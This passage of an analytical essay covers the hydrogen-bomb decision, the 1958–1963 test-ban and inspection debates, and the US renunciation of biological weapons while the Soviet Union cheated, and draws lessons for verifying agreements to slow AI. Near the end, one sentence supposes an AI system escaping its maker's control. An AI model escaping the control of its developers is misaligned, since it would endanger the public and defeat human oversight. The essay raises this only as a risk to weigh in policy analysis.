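Accounts differ on how close the race was because of the Soviet "layer cake" bomb. It was almost 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to sakharov.space, and the Soviets tested it only nine months after the American Mike test. But it needed a large amount of fission material to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel. The Soviets did not test a bomb that could be made arbitrarily large until three years after the Americans had.

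### York's alternative histories

Strauss later said that Truman had decided just in time. Herbert York, a physicist who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, tested that claim in his book *The Advisors* and in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He supposed that the United States had given up the Super in 1950 while continuing to improve its atomic bombs, and that the Soviets had pursued a hydrogen bomb anyway.

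The Soviets would still have tested the layer cake in August 1953. The United States would not have been behind, because it would already have had King, which was slightly more powerful. It would also have seen that the Soviet bomb used fusion, and would have started its own crash program. If that program had taken as long as the real one did after Truman's decision, America would have tested its first hydrogen bomb in April 1956.

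In what York called the worst plausible case, the Soviets would have tested their true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they did. The United States would have been at most five months behind, and perhaps slightly ahead, because by 1953 it would have had faster computers and data from its booster tests. York thought a gap of a few months would hardly matter, because it takes years to turn a first test into a sizable stockpile. The United States would also still have had many more atomic bombs.

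York thought it more probable that, without the Mike test, the Soviets would not have tested a true hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958, after the Americans had. Mike had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues to how that design worked.

The claim that fallout gave the Soviets a clue to the American design is plausible but disputed. The design depended on strongly compressing the fusion fuel before igniting it. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that debris from the Mike test may well have revealed this to the Soviets, and reports that British scientists learned it from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Gorelik believes that Sakharov found the idea independently. If the debris did help, the American program sped up the Soviet weapon, and displacement was negative.

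York's dates also depend on how hard the idea was to find. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found it in 1951. The following year Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at wartime Los Alamos, called the discovery "largely accidental" and thought no other American scientist could have made it. He warned that publicly speeding up the American program would make the Soviets work even harder on a weapon that Americans had good reason to fear. Teller replied that the discovery was a fairly small modification of ideas Fuchs had heard in 1946, so the Soviets might already be well ahead. If Teller was right, a late American program would probably have succeeded quickly, as York assumed. Both countries might have taken much longer if Bethe was right, and there was some chance that only the Soviets would find the idea.

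That chance is the main risk York's dates don't account for. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought it politically unrealistic, because no president could have given up the Super and then survived an apparent Soviet breakthrough. He concluded that Truman chose correctly between the two options he had. York's case still weakens the replacement objection, even if we grant that the Soviets would build the bomb. Bradley could be certain of that and still be wrong that America had to start in 1950, because the need to start then also depended on how much harm a late start would have done.

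### How Moscow would have read restraint

Sakharov, who became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, sided with Teller on this question in his memoirs. In the passage Gorelik translates, he says that Stalin and his circle already knew what the weapon could do and would not have given it up. They would have seen any American halt, temporary or permanent, as either a cunning trick or a sign of "stupidity or weakness." Either way, they would have pressed on, to avoid the trap or exploit the mistake.

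Sakharov knew the Soviet program from the inside and had no wish to flatter Stalin. But he was 28 when Truman made his decision, and he was not advising Stalin. In 1949 the head of the Soviet nuclear project had refused to let Sakharov's group see the intelligence from America. His account of how the leadership would have reacted is an inference, which he wrote down some forty years later. Still, it fits the documents on the early Soviet program, and there is no comparable evidence for the opposite view.

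If he was right, the Soviet leaders held a self-sealing belief, since they would have drawn the same conclusion from an American halt whatever the reason for it. In that case, the committee's majority was wrong to hope that an example of restraint would move them. The Soviet leaders would have been just as suspicious of a pledge, but a pledge didn't rely on goodwill. If Moscow refused to sign, the United States could go ahead after losing perhaps a few months, and if Moscow signed, each side could watch for the other's tests.

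### The proposal to postpone the first test

Vannevar Bush saw early in 1952 that this option was about to disappear. Once either country had tested a hydrogen bomb, it would know how to make one, and an agreement not to test could no longer keep the weapon from existing. Bush was serving on a State Department disarmament panel chaired by Oppenheimer. The panel asked the government to consider postponing the Mike test and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs.

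The agreement would have banned only explosions, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, as the Americans had done with the Soviet atomic test in 1949. Laboratories could have continued theoretical work, so they would not have needed inspection. A side that cheated could prepare in secret, but it could not learn whether its bomb worked without alerting its rival. The ban would also have had to cover devices like the layer cake, which came between a boosted atomic bomb and a true hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi had not clearly defined the line between the two, and their own committee wanted to test boosted bombs.

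By the autumn of 1952, McMahon's worry about being too far behind was much less justified, because the United States had a promising design and was almost ready to test it. If the Soviets had broken an agreement, the United States could have responded with its own test far sooner than in York's worst case. The 1952 proposal was therefore safer for the United States than the 1949 pledge.

Bush took his case to Acheson, who would not try to stop a project with so much momentum. Bundy thought Acheson was almost certainly right that nobody could stop it. No one asked Truman to delay the test, called Mike, for the sake of an agreement, and it went ahead on November 1. Two years later, urging the delay was one of the accusations against Oppenheimer at the hearings that ended his government career, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

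### Was it a real chance?

Bundy believed that the two governments may have missed "a great opportunity for workable arms control." He had been the secretary of Oppenheimer's panel, so he was not a neutral historian. He complained that nobody had explored the idea, but he did not claim that Stalin would have agreed or that an agreement would have lasted. York put the chance of avoiding the weapon through American restraint at well below 50 percent, but thought that avoiding it was worth a small risk. Gorelik, relying on Sakharov and on Soviet documents released in the 1990s, concludes that Teller judged the situation more accurately than many of his colleagues.

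These views can be reconciled, because Gorelik addresses whether Stalin would have stopped and Bundy addresses whether it was worth asking him. Someone who thinks there was a 5% chance that Stalin would accept can agree with both, provided that asking had little downside.

Truman's critics were already blaming him for the communist victory in China, and offering Stalin an agreement not to build the hydrogen bomb, without inspections, would have given them more to attack. A signed pledge might also have slowed American research more than Soviet research, because American physicists, unlike Sakharov's colleagues, were free to find other work. These possible harms are good reasons to doubt the proposal, but officials would have had to weigh them against the benefits of neither side having a hydrogen bomb.

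Strauss and the Joint Chiefs did not make that comparison. They were probably right that the Soviet Union would build the hydrogen bomb if America gave it up alone. It is unknown whether the Soviet Union would also have refused a mutual ban that each side could check from outside the other's borders, since neither government ever raised the idea with the other. By the time the two negotiated limits on testing later in the decade, both had the hydrogen bomb.

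## The nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1963

Fermi and Rabi thought in 1949 that a pledge against the hydrogen bomb needed no inspectors, because other countries would notice a test from far away. That was a fair assumption about explosions of several megatons in the open air. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, including small and underground ones. They argued for five years about whether anyone could check compliance with it.

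Fallout had made testing unpopular. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. It also cites a later government study, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Supporters of a ban also hoped it would slow the arms race and make it harder for other countries to get the bomb.

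### What the experts thought they could detect

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to police a ban. The table gives their conclusions as Scoville reports them in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

| Place of test | Main signs | What the experts expected |
|---|---|---|
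| Atmosphere | Sound waves, a radio pulse, radioactive debris | Good chance of identifying tests down to 1 kiloton |
| Ocean | Underwater sound, which carries up to 10,000 km | Good chance of identifying tests down to 1 kiloton |
| Underground | Seismic waves | 90% of events identified at 5 kilotons, few at 1 kiloton |
| Above 30–50 km | Radiation, light, effects on the upper atmosphere | No recommendation, for lack of experience |

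Underground tests were the difficult case because they shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes it outward in some directions and inward in others. Telling them apart requires at least five stations to record the first movement clearly, and the signal from a small event is too weak for that unless the stations are close together. Western scientists estimated that identifying one-kiloton tests would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviets proposed 100, but agreed when the West suggested designing the system for five-kiloton tests instead, which required 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships.

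Even this network would be unable to distinguish between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year from five-kiloton tests, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, each visit would involve searching 40 to 80 square miles, because the instruments could not locate an event more precisely. The inspectors would look for fresh tunnels and signs of unusual traffic, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material. The experts did not expect the system to catch every test, but they thought a country that cheated could not be sure of escaping detection.

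### The big hole

The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two nuclear powers did the same. Before stopping, the Americans ran a last series of tests, partly to try out underground detection. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, told him that the smallest underground test the network could reliably identify was about 20 kilotons rather than five.

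This was partly a mistake, because the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The Soviets correctly disputed the figure, but the office's work was so secret that years passed before a review found the error.

Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, identified a second difficulty, which was real. A bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less. In theory the cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 200, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one. Killian's successor, George Kistiakowsky, told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 seismic events of at least that size every year, a number based on the mistaken earthquake data. He said that unless inspectors visited all of them, they had a negligible chance of identifying even one of a series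 of small tests. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests "appeared impossible."

A ten-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic meters, the size of a cube 100 meters on each side. A panel that reviewed Latter's theory in 1959 found no flaw in the physics but doubted that the scheme was practical. It estimated the cost at $2 million to $4 million, which a superpower could easily afford. John McCloy, one of the government's disarmament advisers, thought the hole almost impossible to dig, but the physicist Harold Brown, who was advising the negotiators, had decided by December that digging it was much easier than people had supposed. The hole would hide a test only from seismometers. A cheating country would still have to dispose of the excavated earth, and Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, thought his agency could spot that fairly easily.

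### Twenty inspections or three

At first the Soviet Union wanted a veto over every inspection. In 1959 Khrushchev proposed a fixed number of inspections a year instead, and the two sides then bargained over the number.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May–June 1961 | 12–20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | 0 |
| January 1963 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
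| March 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The Harvard Crimson reported the final American figure. Kennedy had privately authorized his negotiator to accept five in January, but the Soviets would not go above three. Khrushchev believed, or claimed to believe, that an American diplomat had already told a Soviet one that two to four would be enough. The American denied saying this, and his interpreter supported his account.

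The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified events above a certain size, of which there were thought to be about 100 a year. If inspectors chose among those 100 at random and always recognized a test site, a single secret test would run a 20% risk of exposure with 20 inspections and a 3% risk with three. With eight secret tests, the risk that at least one would be exposed would be 84% with 20 inspections, 58% with ten and 22% with three. So the number of inspections needed depends on how many secret tests the Soviet Union would need to gain anything worthwhile, and on how much risk its leaders would tolerate.

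The value of a given number of inspections also depends on the number of suspicious earthquakes. If there were only 25 a year, five inspections would be as good against a single test as 20 had been. By 1962 an American research program, Project Vela, had found that the Soviet Union had fewer suspicious earthquakes than earlier estimates, which was one reason the United States could lower the number of inspections it demanded. But a more sensitive network also detects more events that need explaining. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) records that American and British specialists agreed that existing Western instruments detected about 125 shallow Soviet events a year, and that the Geneva network would detect about 1,000.

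Real inspectors might have done better than chance, since spies and aerial photographs could tell them where to look. They might also have done worse. Brown thought an inspection had only a very small chance of finding a test, even in the right area.

### Certainty or deterrence

American officials disagreed about what the inspections were for. In March 1959 Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, told colleagues that they would have to accept an "imperfect" system, and that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence." John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that this was a new idea. A few months later, when officials discussed 100 inspections a year, McCone suggested that even this was not quite enough. Conservative senators, whose votes a treaty would need, demanded an ironclad system.

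No agreement could satisfy that demand. A critic could always describe a test that the network would miss, with a smaller bomb or a bigger hole to muffle the blast. Each added inspection also made the treaty less acceptable to Khrushchev, who saw inspectors as spies. He had some reason to, because Eisenhower valued the chance to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. His limit of three inspections had no better technical basis than McCone's doubts about 100.

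Controls were also a convenient issue for the talks to fail on. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the view that a breakdown over controls would look much better to the public than one over the link to general disarmament. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) reports that by February 1959 a senior American diplomat was saying that propaganda had become the main purpose of the talks. Other officials kept looking for terms, and American offers changed considerably. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have been enough, because the two sides had not agreed on how inspections would work.

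### The moratorium

The three countries did not test for much of the time their diplomats were negotiating. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing one series of tests and shortly before the Americans were due to begin another. All three countries then carried out as many tests as they could before the talks opened on October 31. The Soviets held two more in early November, which Eisenhower chose to overlook. After that the halt lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, although France, which had no part in it, exploded its first bomb in 1960. At the end of 1959 the United States declared itself free to resume testing, but it did not do so during the halt.

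Fear of secret Soviet tests grew anyway. American intelligence reported in April 1961 that the Soviets had probably not cheated, because exposure would do them too much political damage, but Dulles admitted that detecting a small test would be a matter of luck. Robert Komer, on Kennedy's staff, wrote that the military case for testing rested mainly on the growing risk that the Soviets would test in secret, rather than on anything the United States would learn. Nobody could rule out secret tests, since successful cheating would leave no evidence. McDonnell notes that the United States had meanwhile approved its own secret experiments, with nuclear yields of less than a pound of TNT.

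On August 30, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It tested on September 1, held its third test within about five days, and exploded a 50-megaton bomb in October. It must have been preparing while it was still negotiating, and opponents of the moratorium took this as proof that they had been right. The United States responded with its first test on September 15, which yielded 2.6 kilotons, and its hastily assembled series was of little scientific use.

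The opponents were right that an informal halt allows one side to prepare quietly and choose when to end it. But they had mostly warned of hidden tests, and the Soviet tests were public. American instruments detected the first explosion almost immediately, and inspectors looking for secret tests would not have prevented it. The United States was also looking for a way out of the talks. After meeting Khrushchev in June, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was how to break them off so that the Soviets "would seem to be responsible." By early August he thought the country should resume testing fairly soon.

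The moratorium spared the world almost three years of fallout from American, British and Soviet tests, though it probably only postponed some of it, since the superpowers exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. It also left the United States somewhat less ready to test and let the Soviet Union resume testing first. In December 1961 American and British experts judged that the United States was still ahead overall, but that the Soviets could overtake it in two or three years if it did not test in the atmosphere. The damage was therefore limited as long as the United States could respond. When the United States later signed a test ban treaty, it kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric testing, in a program that ran for thirty years and cost at least $1.6 billion.

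### Kennedy's halt and the treaty

In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, Kennedy said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also announced that American and British envoys would go to Moscow for new talks. The Soviets stopped jamming the Voice of America so people could hear the speech, and printed it in full. They also paused testing, without announcing it, according to Matthew Bunn's *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023).

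On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. His proposal left out underground tests, so it did not require inspectors. The Western countries had made similar offers in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and he had rejected them all. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5. ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, explains that the West had long feared that any agreement without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent. The treaty avoided this problem because, like the standstill that Vannevar Bush had proposed in 1952, it covered only explosions that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

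### Did small steps do it?

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for reversing an arms race, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side would announce a concession small enough to be safe but too clear to dismiss, and invite the other to reciprocate in any way it chose. If the other side did, the next concession could be larger. If not, the first side would keep making small concessions for some time to show that it was sincere.

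The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) that the events of 1963 showed such a strategy succeeding. Within ten days of the speech, the superpowers agreed on an emergency "hotline" between their capitals, and the treaty followed within two months. In passages quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Etzioni says that the Soviets began to make their own offers, which put pressure on Washington to match them. He thought the experiment stalled in the autumn because West Germany objected, an election year was approaching, and the administration feared that public hopes were rising too high.

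Kennedy probably wasn't following Osgood. Bidgood found Osgood's book listed among Kennedy's papers, including one copy given by a man in Michigan. But Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned no steps beyond the speech. Kennedy's pledge was also stricter than Osgood's plan, because it would lapse if another country tested in the atmosphere. That made it closer to tit-for-tat, a strategy in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other side. Kennedy could set this condition because he would know at once if another country tested.

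A strategy can work even if nobody has read the book, so the more serious criticism is that other causes explain the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Khrushchev had quarreled with China, and Averell Harriman, the American envoy, believed he wanted a treaty that would isolate it. Both superpowers also wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. And Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, found that this was typical: in most cases where a unilateral step led to cooperation, the two sides had talked first. (This Bunn is George, Matthew's father.)

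Khrushchev turned down a limited treaty in August 1962 and proposed one in July 1963. The missile crisis, the worsening quarrel with China, the failure of the inspection talks and Kennedy's speech came in between, and one case is not enough to separate their effects. Burr and Montford credit the speech and the leaders' secret letters with breaking the deadlock. The speech probably affected the timing and the mood more than it affected Khrushchev's basic interest in a treaty.

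### What the treaty left out

After the treaty, the superpowers exploded hundreds of weapons underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had accepted it only on conditions that included continued testing, and Burr and Montford conclude that it furthered the arms race by making underground tests routine. A 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books called the treaty the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion." France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The treaty still worked as a public health measure, because the superpowers had caused most of the fallout and stopped testing in the atmosphere.

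### How much checking is enough

No one can usefully say whether a test ban or a limit on AI training can be verified until someone specifies how large a breach matters, how soon the other side must catch it, and what catching it would cost.

Some Americans did set a standard for monitoring. In March 1958 a government working group under Hans Bethe, in a report published by the US State Department, judged that with a good monitoring system the Soviets could not significantly improve their weapons by testing, except for small ones, without a great risk of detection. Bethe thought the exception unimportant because the United States already had weapons of every size. Edward Teller, whose laboratory was developing small weapons, thought it mattered a great deal. The dispute over seismology was therefore partly about the value of small bombs, which seismic data could not resolve.

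Catching a secret program within a year would probably have left time to respond, since the Soviets were estimated to need two or three years of unanswered atmospheric testing to pull ahead. The cost of monitoring was harder to judge. A 1960 estimate put 22 stations in the Soviet Union at between $1 billion and $5 billion, and the Soviets would also have lost some secrecy. McDonnell recommends checks intrusive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so intrusive that they become a way of spying. The drawbacks of an agreement have to be compared with the danger of having none. Defense Secretary McNamara argued in 1963 that the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one.

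Without such a standard, opponents can repeat the objection however much detection improves. By 2003, according to Burr and Montford, instruments could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability, which was far better than the Geneva experts had hoped for with underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban still said that it could not be verified. They may have meant smaller tests, but then they needed to explain what a country would gain from tests that small.

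The premise that checking is hopeless can also become self-fulfilling if it stops the research that would improve checking. In 1959 the scientist who led the review of Latter's theory described seismology as still in its infancy. If the United States had given up on checking and funded no further research, it would have kept overestimating the number of Soviet earthquakes. Project Vela corrected the count and found promising new ways to detect underground tests. Research can also help cheats, as it did by producing Latter's hole, but without it neither side could have known how much a cheat could hide.

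## Giving up biological weapons while the Soviet Union cheated

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning them while secretly building the largest biological weapons program in history.

This case supports the replacement objection better than any other. The German bomb and the Soviet missile lead did not exist, and both countries in the hydrogen bomb race built the weapon, so those cases don't show what happens when one side holds back. With biological weapons, the United States gave up its program and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own, as a pessimist would have predicted.

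### Why Nixon gave them up

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War and had stocks ready for use. In 1968 the Army ended a series of large tests in the Pacific that used caged animals on the decks of ships. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who has written extensively on the subject, says in an interview for PBS's *Plague War* that the weapons worked as expected. He calls it a myth that Americans gave up the weapons because they thought them ineffective.

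In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council summarized a government review, the first in over 15 years, and concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility." Their effects were hard to predict or confine. Infection takes time, so retaliating with them would come too late to achieve anything, and in an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favored keeping only defensive research.

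In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) told the public that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences." He was blunter with William Safire, who drafted the announcement. Safire recalled in *Iraqi Germs Cannot Be Ignored* that Nixon saw no point in a germ deterrent the country would never use and said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

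Meselson, who read most of the papers submitted to Nixon, remembers another major argument in them. Biological weapons take a large effort to develop but cost far less than nuclear weapons, so by pioneering them the United States was showing poorer states, and even non-state groups, how to destroy it. The United States did not need biological weapons itself because it already had a nuclear deterrent. Nixon left this argument out of his announcement, and Meselson does not claim to know what persuaded him.

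The Pentagon made a version of the replacement objection. According to Time's *Banning the Germs*, it had insisted that the country needed chemical and biological weapons to match the Soviet Union. Nixon rejected this argument for biological weapons but kept lethal chemical ones for retaliation. The Council's staff had reported general agreement that Soviet chemical forces in Europe surpassed American ones, and an American reply in kind would at least force Soviet troops to fight in masks and protective clothing. Nixon gave up the weapon that his advisers thought would add almost nothing to American defenses and kept the one that might matter in a war, so the renunciation was not part of a general policy of setting a good example.

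### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in August 1969, and until Nixon's announcement only Canada had supported it. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text. Leitenberg (2014) told a congressional hearing, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that they removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. The treaty still banned developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring the weapons. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

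Unlike the nuclear tests banned in 1963, a laboratory that breeds germs for weapons gives off no signal that other countries can detect from outside. Meselson points out that the convention also did not forbid countries to build factories that could make the weapons on demand.

According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program at the end of 1971, a few months before the government signed the treaty that prohibited it. The expanded program had 40 to 50 facilities, some under the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and others under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organization. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

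In 1979 anthrax spores from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk spread through a residential area and killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Western governments still had little good information about the Soviet program until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main laboratories, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the program but repeatedly denied that it existed.

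Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who had run it in their posts. More scientists defected that year, including Ken Alibek, who had been deeply involved in the program. In September Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military biological laboratories, then dragged out the talks on access until they ended in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, the government again claimed that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research. The three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2016.

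The convention failed completely at detecting cheating. Information about the Soviet program came seventeen years after the signing, from Pasechnik's defection rather than from anything in the treaty.

### Did American restraint cause the expansion?

The Soviet records that would explain the decision are still secret, and the scientists who later talked to Western researchers were too junior to have known why the leadership made it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) is the fullest attempt to reconstruct the leadership's motives. Zilinskas had earlier written a history of the program with Leitenberg.

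The dates count against blaming Nixon. The Soviet program began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. It continued while the United States had its own program and after the United States gave it up. American policy was therefore not the main cause of the Soviet program.

Much of the pressure to expand the weapons program came from Soviet scientists. Stalin and Khrushchev had for decades backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, which left Soviet biology far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to help it catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. The remark may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the program's most influential advocate.

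His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who already ran the program and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless now that the country had so many nuclear weapons. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened these skeptics, because the Americans had reached the same conclusion. If so, American restraint had some of the influence in Moscow that Nixon hoped for, but Smirnov's side still won the argument.

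The General Staff had its own reasons to listen to Smirnov. It believed that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969. Secret weapons, which no enemy could prepare for, might make up for weakness elsewhere.

Soviet officials also said that the Americans were cheating. All the former scientists interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that he had seen too little. The official story was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Even a closed laboratory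 could then count as evidence that the work continued elsewhere. According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence found no such place in two decades.

It is unclear who believed the story. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known the truth but did not necessarily pass it on. Some scientists found the briefings crude, but others had evidence that looked good to them. In 1970 a US Army journal published a doctor's speculations about future biological weapons, and in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant the government approved of the idea.

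From 1965 the FBI and the Army also ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of this until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year, a few months before the Soviet decision.

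In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn called the operation "a horrendous mistake", according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. They thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief and led to the growth of the anthrax program in particular. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews with former officials and senior scientists, the operation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true if the false reports influenced one part of a program that Soviet leaders already wanted. Leitenberg also noted that the Central Committee papers he had seen never mention the operation, but those papers date from 1986 onward, so their omission of it is weak evidence about 1971.

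Meselson offers other guesses. Soviet leaders may have thought that Nixon had stopped only once the American weapons worked, and was trying to keep the Soviet Union behind. They may have believed him and gone ahead anyway as a hedge. Or the program may have continued without senior review, as the American one had for 15 years.

On this evidence, Nixon's renunciation probably did not cause the Soviet program to expand. Soviet disbelief may have contributed, and the American deception made the renunciation harder to believe. Continuing the American program would hardly have helped, because the KGB's claim that it still existed would then have been true.

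### What the cheating cost the United States

Substitution, as defined earlier, was close to certain, since the Soviet Union was going to have these weapons whatever the United States did. Displacement was zero or worse, because more than two decades of American work had not discouraged the Soviet program and had given Soviet scientists a good deal of help. Leitenberg found that almost every line of research they pursued after 1972 was already discernible in the American program before 1969. They also appear to have copied American designs from reports that the Defense Department had carelessly made public. Meselson's worry about teaching others was justified, although the country that learned from the American program was a superpower.

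The remaining argument is for building the weapon as insurance, which does not depend on forestalling the rival. As in the German bomb case, this is justified only if *p* × *L* exceeds the cost, *C*. The Soviet program proves that *p*, the chance that the rival is building the weapon, was 1, but it is not evidence about *L*, the harm that having your own would prevent. If *L* is 2 and *C* is 5, building is a mistake even when the rival is certain to build.

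*L* was very low in 1969. American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, and the United States could already threaten worse retaliation with nuclear weapons. *C* included hundreds of millions of dollars, the political damage from keeping a weapon that most people found repugnant, and the risk of showing other countries how to make it. Nixon could therefore risk being wrong about Moscow. His advisers admitted that intelligence on foreign programs was very limited, and they knew of no country that considered biological weapons important to its security. The Soviet Union soon made that judgment look naive, but the advisers' case for giving up the weapons did not depend on it.

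The Soviet program was still dangerous. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that one purpose might have been to spread disease among Americans who survived a nuclear war. Leitenberg doubts that the Soviet forces could have done this, since their delivery systems could not reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska. Western Europe and China were within range, and Zilinskas thinks that every NATO country would have been poorly prepared. The leftover germ collections may still be dangerous. Most of the program's known victims were Soviet citizens, killed at Sverdlovsk.

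These harms and risks came from the Soviet decision to build the weapons and from the West's ignorance of it. Better intelligence would have reduced them, and so would vaccines and other defensive research, which Nixon had kept. An American stockpile would neither have revealed the Soviet program nor protected people from its weapons. A country can therefore be endangered by another's cheating without being worse off for having kept its own word.

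One premise of the verification objection is that a party that complies while others cheat ends up worse off than it would with no agreement. That was false in this case. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the convention, so the treaty didn't require it to give up anything more, and without the treaty the Soviet program would have been legal. The Soviet Union also gained little from cheating, because a program that had to stay secret could not deter anybody. According to the publisher's description of the 2012 history, the program "added nothing to the country's security."

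It is harder to say what the United States gained. Meselson believes that many other countries would have had vigorous programs if America had not stopped, but he named none in the interview. He also believes that America could not have asked others to stop while running its own program. That argument is stronger, though years of American and British protests did not open the Russian military laboratories.

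A critic could reply that the United States was lucky, because Soviet scientists were trying to create new kinds of weapons and might have found one that changed the military balance. Such a weapon would have raised *L* only if an American version would have been a better response to it than nuclear retaliation or a vaccine.

### When the same reasoning fails

The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because they were of little use to it and Nixon relied on nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Neither condition is guaranteed for AI. If the leading AI system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, *L* could be enormous, and even a small chance that a rival was building it would outweigh a large *C*. A state that abstained would also have no similar deterrent against a superintelligence that could defeat even nuclear powers.

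The United States could also safely take 17 years to discover that the Soviet Union was cheating. With a technology that improves quickly and gives the leader an advantage, one year might be too long. AI is also profitable, whereas germ weapons earned nothing, so a country that abstained from AI would give up income and useful products even if it faced no threat.

But the Soviet program is not evidence for these claims about AI. If AI gives a lasting but limited advantage, nuclear deterrence will still work, and a country might tolerate some cheating, as the United States unknowingly did. The size of *C* matters too. An AI system that could escape its maker's control would be more dangerous to own than a guarded stock of germs, and owning one would not necessarily protect a country from a rival's.

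The Soviet program is proof that someone worse did build biological weapons, but not that giving them up was a mistake. It is also a good reason to expect that a rival might sign an agreement to slow AI and secretly break it. Anyone who cites the program against a proposal to slow AI still has to show that having the technology themselves would make them safer.

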